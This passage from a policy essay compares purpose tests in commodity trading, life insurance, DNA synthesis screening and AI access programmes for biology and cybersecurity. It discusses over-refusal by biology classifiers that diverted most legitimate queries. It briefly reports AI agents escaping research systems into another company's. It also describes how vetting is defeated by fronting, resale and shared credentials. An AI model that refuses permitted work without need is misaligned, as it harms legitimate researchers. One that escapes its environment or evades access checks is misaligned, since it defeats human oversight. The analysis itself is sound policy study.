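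But the dealer mostly learns the client's purpose from the client. Mondaq's *CFTC Adopts New Position Limits for Physical Commodity Derivatives* reports that dealers may rely in good faith on clients' statements that they are hedging. A false statement is riskier for a client than silence was, since it creates a record that investigators can use. Still, the rule resolves the 2009 question about verification largely by letting dealers accept the client's word.

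The CFTC also raised the position limits. CME Group's *New Single- and All-Month Position Limits in CBOT Grain and Oilseed Products* announced a wheat limit of 12,000 contracts from January 2012, and the 2020 rule raised it again. DTN's *CFTC Finalizes New Limits* (2020) reports that the delivery-month limit for wheat rose from 600 contracts to 1,200. The campaign group Better Markets told the CFTC that with limits this high, ending the dealers' exemption might have very little effect.

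Outside the delivery month, the CFTC calculates the limit as 10% of the first 50,000 open contracts in a market and 2.5% of the rest. A market with 400,000 open contracts gets a limit of 13,750. If speculators add another 100,000, the limit under this formula rises to 16,250. Heavy speculation can therefore justify a higher limit on speculators when the agency next recalculates it.

An investor can also divide a bet among several dealers. A pension fund that wants exposure to 20,000 contracts could sign index swaps with two dealers, each of which buys 10,000 futures and stays under a 12,000 limit. The fund's own swaps would not count toward the limit, because the rule excludes index contracts and covers only swaps whose important terms are identical to those of a futures contract subject to a limit. Strongin predicted in 2009 that limits would split positions in this way without shrinking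 them, and warned that many dealers rushing to sell at once could be more dangerous than a few.

The CFTC narrowed the definition of a hedge but relaxed the paperwork. Hedgers no longer file monthly reports with the agency. They give the information to the exchange, typically once a year, when they apply for an exemption from the exchange's own limits. If a kind of hedge is not on the CFTC's list, the exchange first decides whether to allow it, and the agency then has ten business days to object. The list now includes hedges of grain that a merchant expects to buy and sell but has not yet contracted for. Merchants need these hedges, but a forecast is harder to check than grain in storage.

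### Insurance on other people's lives

In eighteenth-century London, people could insure a stranger's life and collect if the stranger died. They took out policies on politicians and other public figures, much as traders now buy event contracts. Parliament condemned this as "a mischievous kind of gaming" in the Life Assurance Act 1774, which made a policy void if the beneficiary had no interest in the insured life. The Act also required the policy to name the beneficiary and limited the payout to the value of the beneficiary's interest.

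The distinction resembles the one between hedging and speculation. A family that depends on a parent's wages loses money if the parent dies, and a lender may not be repaid if a borrower dies. A stranger who holds a policy on someone's life loses nothing when that person dies and collects the payout, so the stranger also has a reason to want the death. The law treats people as having an interest in their own lives, so anyone may buy a policy on themselves and choose who receives the money.

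In 1854, English judges decided in *Dalby v India and London Life Assurance Company* that a policyholder needed an insurable interest only when the policy began. A lender who insured a borrower's life could keep the policy after the borrower repaid the loan. American states generally followed the same rule. The rule is practical because policies last for decades, during which people divorce, repay debts and leave business partnerships. Few would pay premiums for years if such a change could make the policy worthless.

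The owner of a valid policy can usually sell it. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), a man who needed money for an operation had sold his policy to his surgeon for $100, and the US Supreme Court let the surgeon keep the proceeds. Justice Holmes wrote that a policy is a form of saving and is worth less to an owner who cannot sell it. He distinguished this sale from a case in which a person with an insurable interest lends their name to someone without one, as a cover for a wager.

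In the early 2000s, investors built a business on the cases between those two. They or their agents approached people, mostly in their seventies or older, arranged large policies on their lives, funded the premiums and later took over the policies, often through a trust. The industry calls this stranger-originated life insurance. An insurer usually has only two years to challenge false statements in an application, so investors often waited until that period had passed.

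In a hypothetical case, an investor pays an elderly man $150,000 to take out a $5 million policy on his own life, then covers the premiums of $200,000 a year. If the man dies after eight years, the investor has spent $1.75 million and collects $5 million. If he lives for 25 years, the investor has spent $5.15 million and loses money. Parliament banned such bets on strangers' lives in 1774, but this policy initially belongs to the man whose life it insures.

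### The Price Dawe decision

The Delaware Supreme Court considered such an arrangement in *PHL Variable Insurance Company v. Price Dawe 2006 Insurance Trust* (2011). An insurance trust in Price Dawe's name, whose beneficiary was a family trust, obtained a $9 million policy on his life in 2007. Within two months, an investor acquired the family trust's interest. Dawe died in 2010. When the insurance trust claimed the money, the insurer went to federal court, which referred three questions of state law to the Delaware Supreme Court.

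The judges first held that the two-year limit does not protect a policy that lacked an insurable interest at the start. Such a policy is a wager and was never a valid contract, so the insurer can contest it even after the insured person has died.

They then held that people may insure their own lives and sell the policy immediately, even if they always meant to sell it. But an investor may not use the insured person to obtain a policy that the investor could not have bought. To tell the two apart, a court has to find out who really procured the policy, and the best evidence is who paid the premiums. Likewise, a trust has an insurable interest if the insured person set it up and funded it, but not if an investor supplied the money under a deal made in advance.

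Two people with identical intentions can therefore get different results. A woman who pays the first premiums from her savings and sells the policy a month later has a valid policy, but her neighbour's policy is invalid if she signed the same form because an investor had promised to pay for everything. This spares the court from having to establish what an elderly person intended several years ago, though it may seem arbitrary. Payments leave records, and a person who spends their own money is less likely to be acting for somebody else. Investors can try to disguise their payments as loans, in which case the court has to ask whether the insured person would ever have had to repay them.

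The court answered the legal questions and left the federal court to decide whether Dawe's own policy was valid. The test also comes late, after the policy has been sold. An insurer that checked at the application stage who was funding the policy would lose a sale, while one that waits can collect premiums for years and then dispute the claim. The threat of a void policy deters investors, but it gives insurers little reason to screen applications carefully.

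### The methods and what works against them

Four methods recur in the two markets, usually in combination.

| Method | In commodity trading | In life insurance | What a gatekeeper can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fronting: a qualified person acts for someone who would fail | A dealer buys futures to cover a pension fund's bet | An elderly person applies for a policy that an investor wants | Trace who pays and who gains |
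| Relabelling: the same position gets a description that passes | A bet on wheat becomes the hedge of a swap | An investor's policy becomes a family trust's | Ask where the risk came from |
| Passing a check made only once | A dealer adds new clients under an old exemption | The interest lapses and the policy continues | Repeat the check |
| Resale: a qualified person passes the benefit on | A dealer sells commodity exposure to many investors | The insured person sells the policy | Restrict transfers, or delay them |

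Fronting and resale can look the same afterwards, because the benefit ends up with somebody who never faced the test. The difference is whether the parties agreed to the transfer beforehand, and they have a strong incentive not to put that agreement in writing. Some US states avoid having to prove an agreement by banning most sales in the first few years of a policy. An investor must then pay premiums for longer without secure ownership, which makes fronting less attractive.

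The dealers had a genuine risk and the elderly applicants were insuring their own lives, so a reviewer who only verified the form would have approved them. They needed no forged documents, and better identity checks would not have stopped them. AI companies that forbid approved users to share their access face the same difficulty, since an applicant may be exactly who they claim to be and still share it.

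### The cost of a strict test

A purpose test that strictly limits speculators can hurt the hedgers it is meant to protect, because they often need speculators to trade with. If farmers want to sell 100,000 wheat contracts and millers want to buy only 60,000, speculators have to buy the other 40,000. If the limit holds speculators to 30,000, the farmers must either leave 10,000 contracts' worth of wheat unhedged or accept a price low enough to attract other buyers.

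Banks, fund managers and two exchanges made this argument against the 2020 rule, warning that ending the dealers' exemption would take money out of the market. The hedgers they said would suffer mostly disagreed. Cotton merchants, the National Grain and Feed Association and a council of farmer co-operatives all supported ending it, according to the CFTC, and some said that index positions distorted prices. This is good evidence that many hedgers did not think they needed these particular speculators. It is weaker evidence that they could do without speculators generally, because the same rule raised the limits on speculative positions, and the Commodity Markets Council expected the increase to make up for much of the lost trading.

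A similar problem arises in life insurance. Suppose a 78-year-old widow can no longer afford the premiums on a policy she bought decades ago to protect her husband. Her insurer offers her $40,000 to give it up, and an investor offers $200,000 to buy it. If the law required every owner to have an interest in her life, the investor could not buy the policy, and she would have to take the $40,000. The rule would protect her from an owner who profits from her early death, but it would cost her $160,000. Under *Grigsby* and *Price Dawe*, she can choose whether to sell to the investor, provided that the policy was really hers to begin with.

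## Checking the purpose of customers for synthetic DNA and biology AI

A company that sells synthetic DNA has to judge its customer before it ships, because it can't take the DNA back. With life insurance, by contrast, a court can still find out years after the sale who paid for the policy.

Biologists order synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. They use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and drugs. A small number of orders match the DNA of dangerous pathogens or toxins, which US policy calls "sequences of concern". Even these orders often have a legitimate purpose, since vaccine developers may need to work with parts of the virus they are targeting.

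### What a supplier checks

DNA suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with known sequences of concern. For an order to be legitimate, both the customer and their institution must be legitimate, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which published guides to the 2024 US rules.

Suppose a researcher orders DNA that matches part of a dangerous virus. The supplier can look up the university and confirm that the researcher works in a virology laboratory there, which shows that the researcher could plausibly need the DNA. It can also read the researcher's own description of the project, which explains this particular order. Finally, it can ask for proof that the project was approved by the university's biosafety committee, which reviews experiments with hazardous biological material. Of these checks, only the committee's approval shows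 that someone other than the researcher has examined the project.

Screening orders first reduces the time staff spend asking these questions. If a hypothetical supplier receives 10,000 orders a month and its software flags 100, spending an hour on each flagged customer would take 100 hours a month, compared with 10,000 hours if staff questioned everyone. The CFTC had no equivalent screen for futures orders, because a speculator's order looks the same as a farmer's.

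### From self-attestation to verification

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), it revised the guidance in 2023, and an executive order then made screening a condition of federal research funding. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

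From 26 April 2025, the 2024 framework was to require recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that attested to following it, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025). Buyers could confirm this by finding the statement on the supplier's website. The CDC, the US public health agency, drafted a form for the attestation, but suppliers could attest in other ways. The attestation resembled the self-certification that replaced approval of futures contracts in 2000.

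On 5 May 2025, nine days after the buying rule was due to begin, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. The order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The White House published the replacement 18 months later, on 5 November 2026.

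The new policy moves towards outside checks, whereas futures regulation has moved away from them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for research institutions, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening services and verify that the services meet them. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

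Buyers also face penalties. A recipient of federal funding that violates the screening policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy, and they are better placed than suppliers to do so.

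As of December 2026, the policy has replaced the 2024 framework, but its requirements take effect in stages, the last in October 2027. It is executive policy, so a future administration can revise it, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them.

The European Union's rules on explosive ingredients are broader in this respect because they apply regardless of who funds the customer. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) compares the US effort on DNA screening with parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that US rules on who may sell to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want American customers.

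Large US suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, according to NTI. Such a law would help careful suppliers, which now pay for screening and lose the sales they refuse, by holding their competitors to the same rules. In June, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter, published by GEN (2026), that also called for mandatory screening.

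### Testing the suppliers

IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* recounts how, in 2006, journalists from the *Guardian* easily got a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a residential address. Checking the sequence should have raised questions because it came from smallpox, and checking the customer should have raised questions because the delivery address was a home rather than a laboratory. The resulting controversy may have pushed governments and industry towards screening.

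A single purchase cannot show what share of suppliers would have filled the order, and this one took place before the government had issued any guidance. A useful audit would report how many suppliers it tested and how many filled the order. It would also have to assess sequence screening and customer screening separately. If well-known biosecurity researchers place a test order in their own names, a supplier that fills it may have checked them and correctly concluded that they were honest, so it could fairly object to being counted as a failure. Such a test would provide some evidence about sequence screening but very little about whether the supplier can recognise a customer without a legitimate purpose.

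NIST is due to run tests of this kind on both screening services and suppliers, but its duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts the money will arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, give targets for 2030 that could be used to judge such tests. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

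Their remaining target is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that published information should not reveal which suppliers are likely to let a bad order through. This is sensible, because criminals looked for the EU countries with the loosest rules on explosives. But it conflicts with the case Comcast's researchers made for open rules on AI access. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the total number of failures but give the names only to regulators and the suppliers themselves, although customers could not then avoid the careless suppliers.

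Monrad and colleagues also warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further work, and that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped. They think reporting signs of misuse to law enforcement is an increasingly important complement to refusals. The new policy does some of this by sending flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Reporting helps because a refused customer can try another supplier, and only someone who sees reports from both will notice.

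### Access to life-science models

An AI model can help a biologist long before anyone orders DNA, so developers have begun to check purpose at that earlier stage. They use a classifier, software that sorts requests by risk, where DNA suppliers screen sequences, and they require an application for access where suppliers check customers.

One of OpenAI's programmes, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and what it intends to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weaponisation "or other acute risks".

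A second programme covers OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". The last condition resembles the EU seller's question about whether a chemical fits the customer's trade. Approved uses range from drug development and public health to supervised teaching.

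OpenAI divides applicants for its specialised biology models, GPT-Rosalind, into two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that the Discovery tier supports everyday work, such as reading the literature and planning experiments, using an older model under stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, and requires a further review. Companies apply under a business agreement, while US university laboratories can apply through their lead scientist. In both cases OpenAI requires verification and approves a particular organisation or laboratory, so an email address from the same university is not enough to get access.

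OpenAI restricts approved users to internal projects and bars them from sharing their credentials or building the model into a product for outsiders. These restrictions target resale and fronting, which defeated the purpose tests in insurance and commodity trading. OpenAI can withdraw access from users who break the rules, but a researcher can still show a colleague an answer.

Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, that gives vetted professionals a version of its best model with safeguards suited to research and all other safeguards still in place. When the company announced that model, it had enrolled only the first participants, and access was limited to US organisations. For some smaller projects, Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offers possible exemptions to applicants whose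 work is likely to set off the biology classifiers.

### What honest scientists lose

Legitimate biology requests are hard to distinguish from harmful ones by their text alone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only that step could reasonably have blocked it.

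When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, Opus 5. It expected and accepted many false refusals because misuse could be catastrophic and its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to cause harm. In August 2026, it introduced a retrained classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85%.

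The 85% figure is weak evidence about working scientists, though. The people who gained most were students, patients asking about test results, and doctors with clinical questions. Anthropic still deliberately diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A vaccine researcher whose request is diverted to Opus 5 is worse off, but the classifier has worked as intended, so making it more accurate would not help.

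Campbell and colleagues measured wrongful refusals in cybersecurity using requests they knew were legitimate. Someone could do the same in biology by taking requests from projects that a biosafety committee had already approved and counting how many each model refused or diverted. This would help measure the "high friction" that OpenAI admits its standard safeguards can cause for some researchers.

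Anthropic's own results give some idea of what a laboratory could lose from a refusal. Anthropic reports that nearly half of Claude Mythos 5.1's designs worked in laboratory tests of proteins meant to attach to a target in the body, an early step in making many drugs. It puts the usual rate in the field at 10–15%. A laboratory that needs ten working designs would have to test about 20 at the higher rate and between 67 and 100 at the usual one. The comparison does not include Opus 5, so it overstates the loss if Opus 5 also beats the usual rate.

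Blocking nearly everything was defensible for the weeks it took to build a better classifier, given how bad the worst outcome could be. It is harder to defend for long when so few users can get an exemption. A vaccine laboratory in Kenya or Brazil could not have joined Anthropic's programme at first, however good its evidence, because of where it was located. OpenAI's offer for academic laboratories also excludes applicants by country. Checking a foreign institution takes more work, and governments may have security reasons for starting at home, but refusing an applicant on these grounds does not assess whether its purpose is legitimate.

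### Scientists with the wrong purpose

All these programmes give a lot of weight to working for a recognised institution. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A scientific career is therefore weak evidence of a harmless purpose. It shows that someone has a use for a biology model, but also that they could act on its answers.

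Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a state can give its scientists a real laboratory, real colleagues and a project description that fits the laboratory's official mission, so checking affiliation works much better against a lone impostor than against them.

A check that stops only impostors may still be worth having if they far outnumber state scientists or are more likely to act. Approval does not prove good intentions, so monitoring matters afterward. Anthropic discovered its problem by looking at how people used the model.

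### Specialised biology models

Large AI companies can afford staff to review applications, but many biology models, such as those that predict a protein's shape, are narrower tools that a small academic group can build and publish. Once anyone can download such a model, its developers cannot check each user's purpose before granting access.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative with money from Sentinel Bio, proposes managed access for this kind of tool. Under managed access, the developer controls who can use a tool and how, instead of simply releasing it. For instance, a developer could run the model on its own servers and let approved scientists send it requests. The developer could then still monitor use and withdraw access.

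Letting only approved users run a biology model through a server also has drawbacks. Scientists often need to inspect a model to find its mistakes, or retrain it on their own data, and both are harder through a server. A group of five researchers may have nobody to read applications from a thousand laboratories. Developers would probably need a shared service to verify users, and should require verification only for the few tools whose misuse could cause serious harm.

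Another approach is to control the sensitive biological data that developers train models on. An international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter control of this data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). A purpose test would then apply to the people who want to train a model on the data. They are far fewer than the people who might use the finished model, so a gatekeeper could examine each one more carefully.

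### Who checks the evidence

Most of the evidence in these programmes comes from the applicant or the applicant's employer. The table shows who else could confirm it.

| What the applicant offers | Who could confirm it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A passport or other identity document | The government that issued it | What the person will do |
| A job at a research institution | The institution | Whether this request is part of the job |
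| A description of the project | A funder or biosafety committee that has reviewed it | Whether the applicant will keep to it |
| A promise to control misuse by staff | An outside auditor | Whether the controls work in practice |

OpenAI checks the government ID and basic business information of applicants for life-sciences access, but relies more on trust for the rest. In the biology access form, applicants declare that their answers are accurate, and a false answer is a breach of contract. They also tick boxes stating, among other things, that they have controls against misuse by insiders and a named person in charge of those controls. They must report any misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the access in violation of the terms.

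The declarations are most useful for making careless institutions more careful. A drug company with lawyers and a reputation will take those terms seriously, but someone planning to make a weapon won't worry much about breach of contract.

The four requirements at the top of the form do not include approval from a biosafety committee, although OpenAI reserves the right to ask for further documents. A committee's approval would be better evidence than a project description, particularly if OpenAI got it directly from the committee. OpenAI could then compare the approval with the access requested and ask about any discrepancy, such as when a committee has approved work on one virus and the applicant wants help with another.

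Biosafety committees have limits as gatekeepers for AI. They usually examine whether laboratory work is safe, not whether the scientist is honest. They also belong to the institution that employs the applicant, so they are independent of the scientist but not of the employer. And they may never review a project done entirely on a computer.

They would also need more staff. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new DNA policy alone to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers, according to 王. If every AI company also asked these officers to confirm every biologist's project, the officers would have little time to examine any project properly. A single confirmation that a scientist could use with several AI companies and DNA suppliers would save much of that work. It would need to name the project and expire when the project ended.

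## OpenAI's vetted access for security work, and the effect of open-weight models

Security research has no equivalent of the biosafety committee. A penetration tester, who breaks into a client's systems to find weak points, normally has the client's written permission, but a researcher who looks for flaws in free software needs nobody's approval. When OpenAI decides who may use its most permissive models for security work, it therefore often has to judge a purpose that no outside body has examined.

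### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. Individuals who verified their identity would get fewer refusals, and a few invited organisations could ask for models with looser limits. In April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less.

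OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred clear criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate over time. Automated criteria are quick and treat applicants alike. But software can match a face to a passport much more easily than it can assess a research plan, so automating a purpose test tends to reduce it to an identity check.

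OpenAI introduced the name Daybreak in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). At first the name referred to OpenAI's security products, and Trusted Access was the set of rules for using them. OpenAI now uses Daybreak for the access programme too.

Since August the programme has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer blocks, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the Linux findings.

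OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models at different access tiers completed requests for advanced security work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue approval makes almost no difference for requests like these, so the important decision is whether to grant Red access.

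One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a Mac program that bypasses the computer's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it and the other models refused. A penetration tester might want this program to show a client what a thief could take.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was not clearly better than Sol at security work. It was better at turning known flaws into exploits and judging how serious new flaws were, but Sol wrote better vulnerability reports and did better on a harder exploit test that limited the number of steps. Red approval therefore mainly gives a customer a model that will do security work, rather than a more capable one, and this affects how it compares with free models.

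### Following one application

Suppose a security firm with 12 employees tests hospital networks and wants Red access. In its application, the firm would give details about the organisation, the person applying, any existing relationship with OpenAI and how it plans to use the models. It would also state whether it is a government body or works for one.

The Telugu version of OpenAI's application form gives the contract terms in English. The firm warrants that its answers are correct and promises to report any important change. A false answer is a material breach of contract. OpenAI grants access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Authorisation is the easiest of these conditions to prove, because the firm can produce the hospital's written permission. "Defensive" is harder to define, because the terms also allow penetration testing, which uses an attacker's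 methods.

The employee who submits the form declares that they have authority to sign and that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. A short verification step follows, with a government ID check and a request for basic business information.

OpenAI's reviewers consider the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor has little to do with whether a purpose is legitimate. A firm that protects three hospitals has as good a reason to want the models as one that protects 3,000, but it can contribute less to everyone else's security.

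If OpenAI approves the firm, an administrator must still turn on access for particular employees or projects. The firm can then test a hospital's systems with the hospital's permission. It can't share its access with the hospital's staff or build the model into a product it sells. Security companies that want to sell such products go through a separate partner programme, which by September had led to more than 35 products and services. The programme lets OpenAI choose its resellers, but it also puts another company between OpenAI and the person who benefits.

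OpenAI can suspend a firm's access without a refund if it thinks this is necessary for safety. The firm must also pay any third-party claims that result from use in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. One such claim could bankrupt a 12-person firm, which gives it a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a shell company with no assets doesn't have the same incentive.

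Individuals follow a different route. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, the identity checks that banks use, and other signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. The company Persona runs the process. Individuals must also be adults with a paid plan, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Comcast's researchers complained about this kind of unexplained refusal. OpenAI has a reason to withhold the details, since dishonest applicants could learn from a full explanation what to change. But it could tell applicants whether the problem was their identity, location or stated use without revealing how it detected the problem.

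### Government users

Government users accept additional terms, which require their work to support an approved government mission, a government computer environment, or infrastructure that a government has validated as needing protection. Contractors may use this access only for that work, not for their own company's security or products. The terms also forbid offensive operations, phishing, sabotage and data theft.

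When a government confirms that a power station is protected infrastructure, OpenAI gets some evidence of purpose from outside the application. But many governments attack other countries' computers as well as defending their own, sometimes using the same agencies. Governments that cannot legally agree to compensate OpenAI are also exempt from that duty. If a government breaks the rules, OpenAI's practical sanction is to withdraw access.

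On 23 September 2026, OpenAI said it would offer Daybreak to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's incident response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and energy systems. Few applicants have such public evidence that they need help with defence. But a country at war could also use the same tools for other purposes, so OpenAI still has to watch which teams get them and what those teams do.

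### Verified, attested and observed

From 1 October 2026, individuals who already had access needed a physical security key to keep it. The August announcement had set the date at 1 September. The key is a small device that completes a sign-in, so someone who steals only the password can't get into the account. A passkey saved on a phone does not count. A user who turns off the required security settings can lose approval and have to apply again.

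The ID check links a real person to an account, and the key protects the account afterwards. The key also makes the account harder to lend casually, because a borrower needs the key to sign in. OpenAI learns nothing from the key about why the person wants access.

Organisations have a separate process. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) allowed them to attest that their staff signed in with a phishing-resistant method. An organisation with more powerful models could therefore sign a statement, while individuals on the less permissive tier had to show OpenAI a working key. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has since added technical checks, including a list of internet addresses the organisation may send requests from.

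The table sorts the main requirements by how OpenAI can know that an applicant meets them.

| | What OpenAI verifies | What the applicant attests | What only later use can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Government ID and age | Authority to sign for the organisation | Somebody else using the account |
| Organisation | Basic business details | Accurate answers and internal approval | Access by staff who don't need it |
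| Account | A physical key, for individuals | Secure sign-in, for organisations under the May rules | Stolen or shared credentials |
| Purpose | How well the stated use fits the applicant | Legitimate and defensive work | Requests that don't fit the stated use |
| Target | No routine check described | Ownership or permission to test | Attacks on systems outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI knows a good deal about the people using its models but much less about the systems they target. In its May announcement, it says that broader access depends on more confidence about who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

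For some targets, it would be easy to check that the applicant controls them. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already ask applicants to prove control by putting a code on the site. A hospital could do the same before a security test, and OpenAI could then limit the model to the hospital's network addresses. This wouldn't work for software such as Linux, which anyone may download and study without permission. Whether a Linux researcher's purpose was legitimate depends on whether they report the flaws they find or sell them to criminals.

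OpenAI can monitor customers only if it can see how they use its models. In April it warned that permissive models might come with restrictions for customers whose data it does not keep, and for those who reach its models through another company's platform. Even with full records of customers' requests, OpenAI cannot see what they do with the answers.

Even an honest customer can cause harm if the model goes beyond its instructions. Brockman's *The Defender's Window* describes an incident in which a group of AI agents broke out of OpenAI's research systems and into those of another AI company, Hugging Face. No purpose test on customers would have prevented it. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run agents in isolated environments and specify which systems the agents may touch, which protects against this problem.

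### What the published numbers show

OpenAI has published little about the programme's results. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) said in September that "thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces" were using the programme. The company's announcements and help pages don't give the number of applications, refusals or removals for misuse.

The number of approvals doesn't show how strict OpenAI's vetting is unless we also know how many organisations applied. OpenAI refused about 9% of applicants if 2,200 applied, but 90% if 20,000 did. The CFTC's record of never prohibiting a contract likewise didn't show how strict its review was.

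OpenAI did report one set of removals, but not how many accounts were affected. After discovering a technical fault in its verification process, it withdrew access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologised. Some of these users had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. The episode shows that OpenAI is willing to withdraw access, and that the identity check, which should be the most reliable part of the vetting process, can fail for reasons other than applicants lying.

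OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but the company expects them to reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards. The claim is sensible, but outsiders would need more data to test it. The most useful data would be how many approved users OpenAI caught misusing access, how it caught them, and how long detection took.

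### Kimi K3.1 Pro

These access controls apply only to models on OpenAI's servers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it without stating a purpose.

Moonshot instead tried to limit what its model could do. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks while keeping general programming skills, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026). The released model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removals.

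The released model therefore fails on about one in ten of the tasks that the other version could do. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3%, so the new model is still a far better hacking tool despite the removals. General programming skill probably explains much of the improvement, since exploits are programs. Someone with suitable data could also retrain the model and might recover part of what Moonshot removed.

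Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A release at 81% therefore did not raise the best score among open models on this test, but a release at 90.5% would have. The weakness of this standard is that it loosens as rivals release stronger models. If a rival published a model that scored 95%, Moonshot could release one at 94% and still meet the standard.

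Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This argument has some force for defenders who cannot join Daybreak because of where they live, or who cannot send confidential code to an American company. They can use a free model instead, but so can their attackers.

Governments could restrict what developers release. In October, China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and limiting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. The effect on open models would depend on whether the final rules counted publishing weights as an export. The rules could not recall copies of weights that people had already downloaded.

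### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its measure combines many tests of general ability. The gap on this scale is 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models trail closed ones by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. On these figures, a capability that only closed models have today will probably be available in open models in four to ten months.

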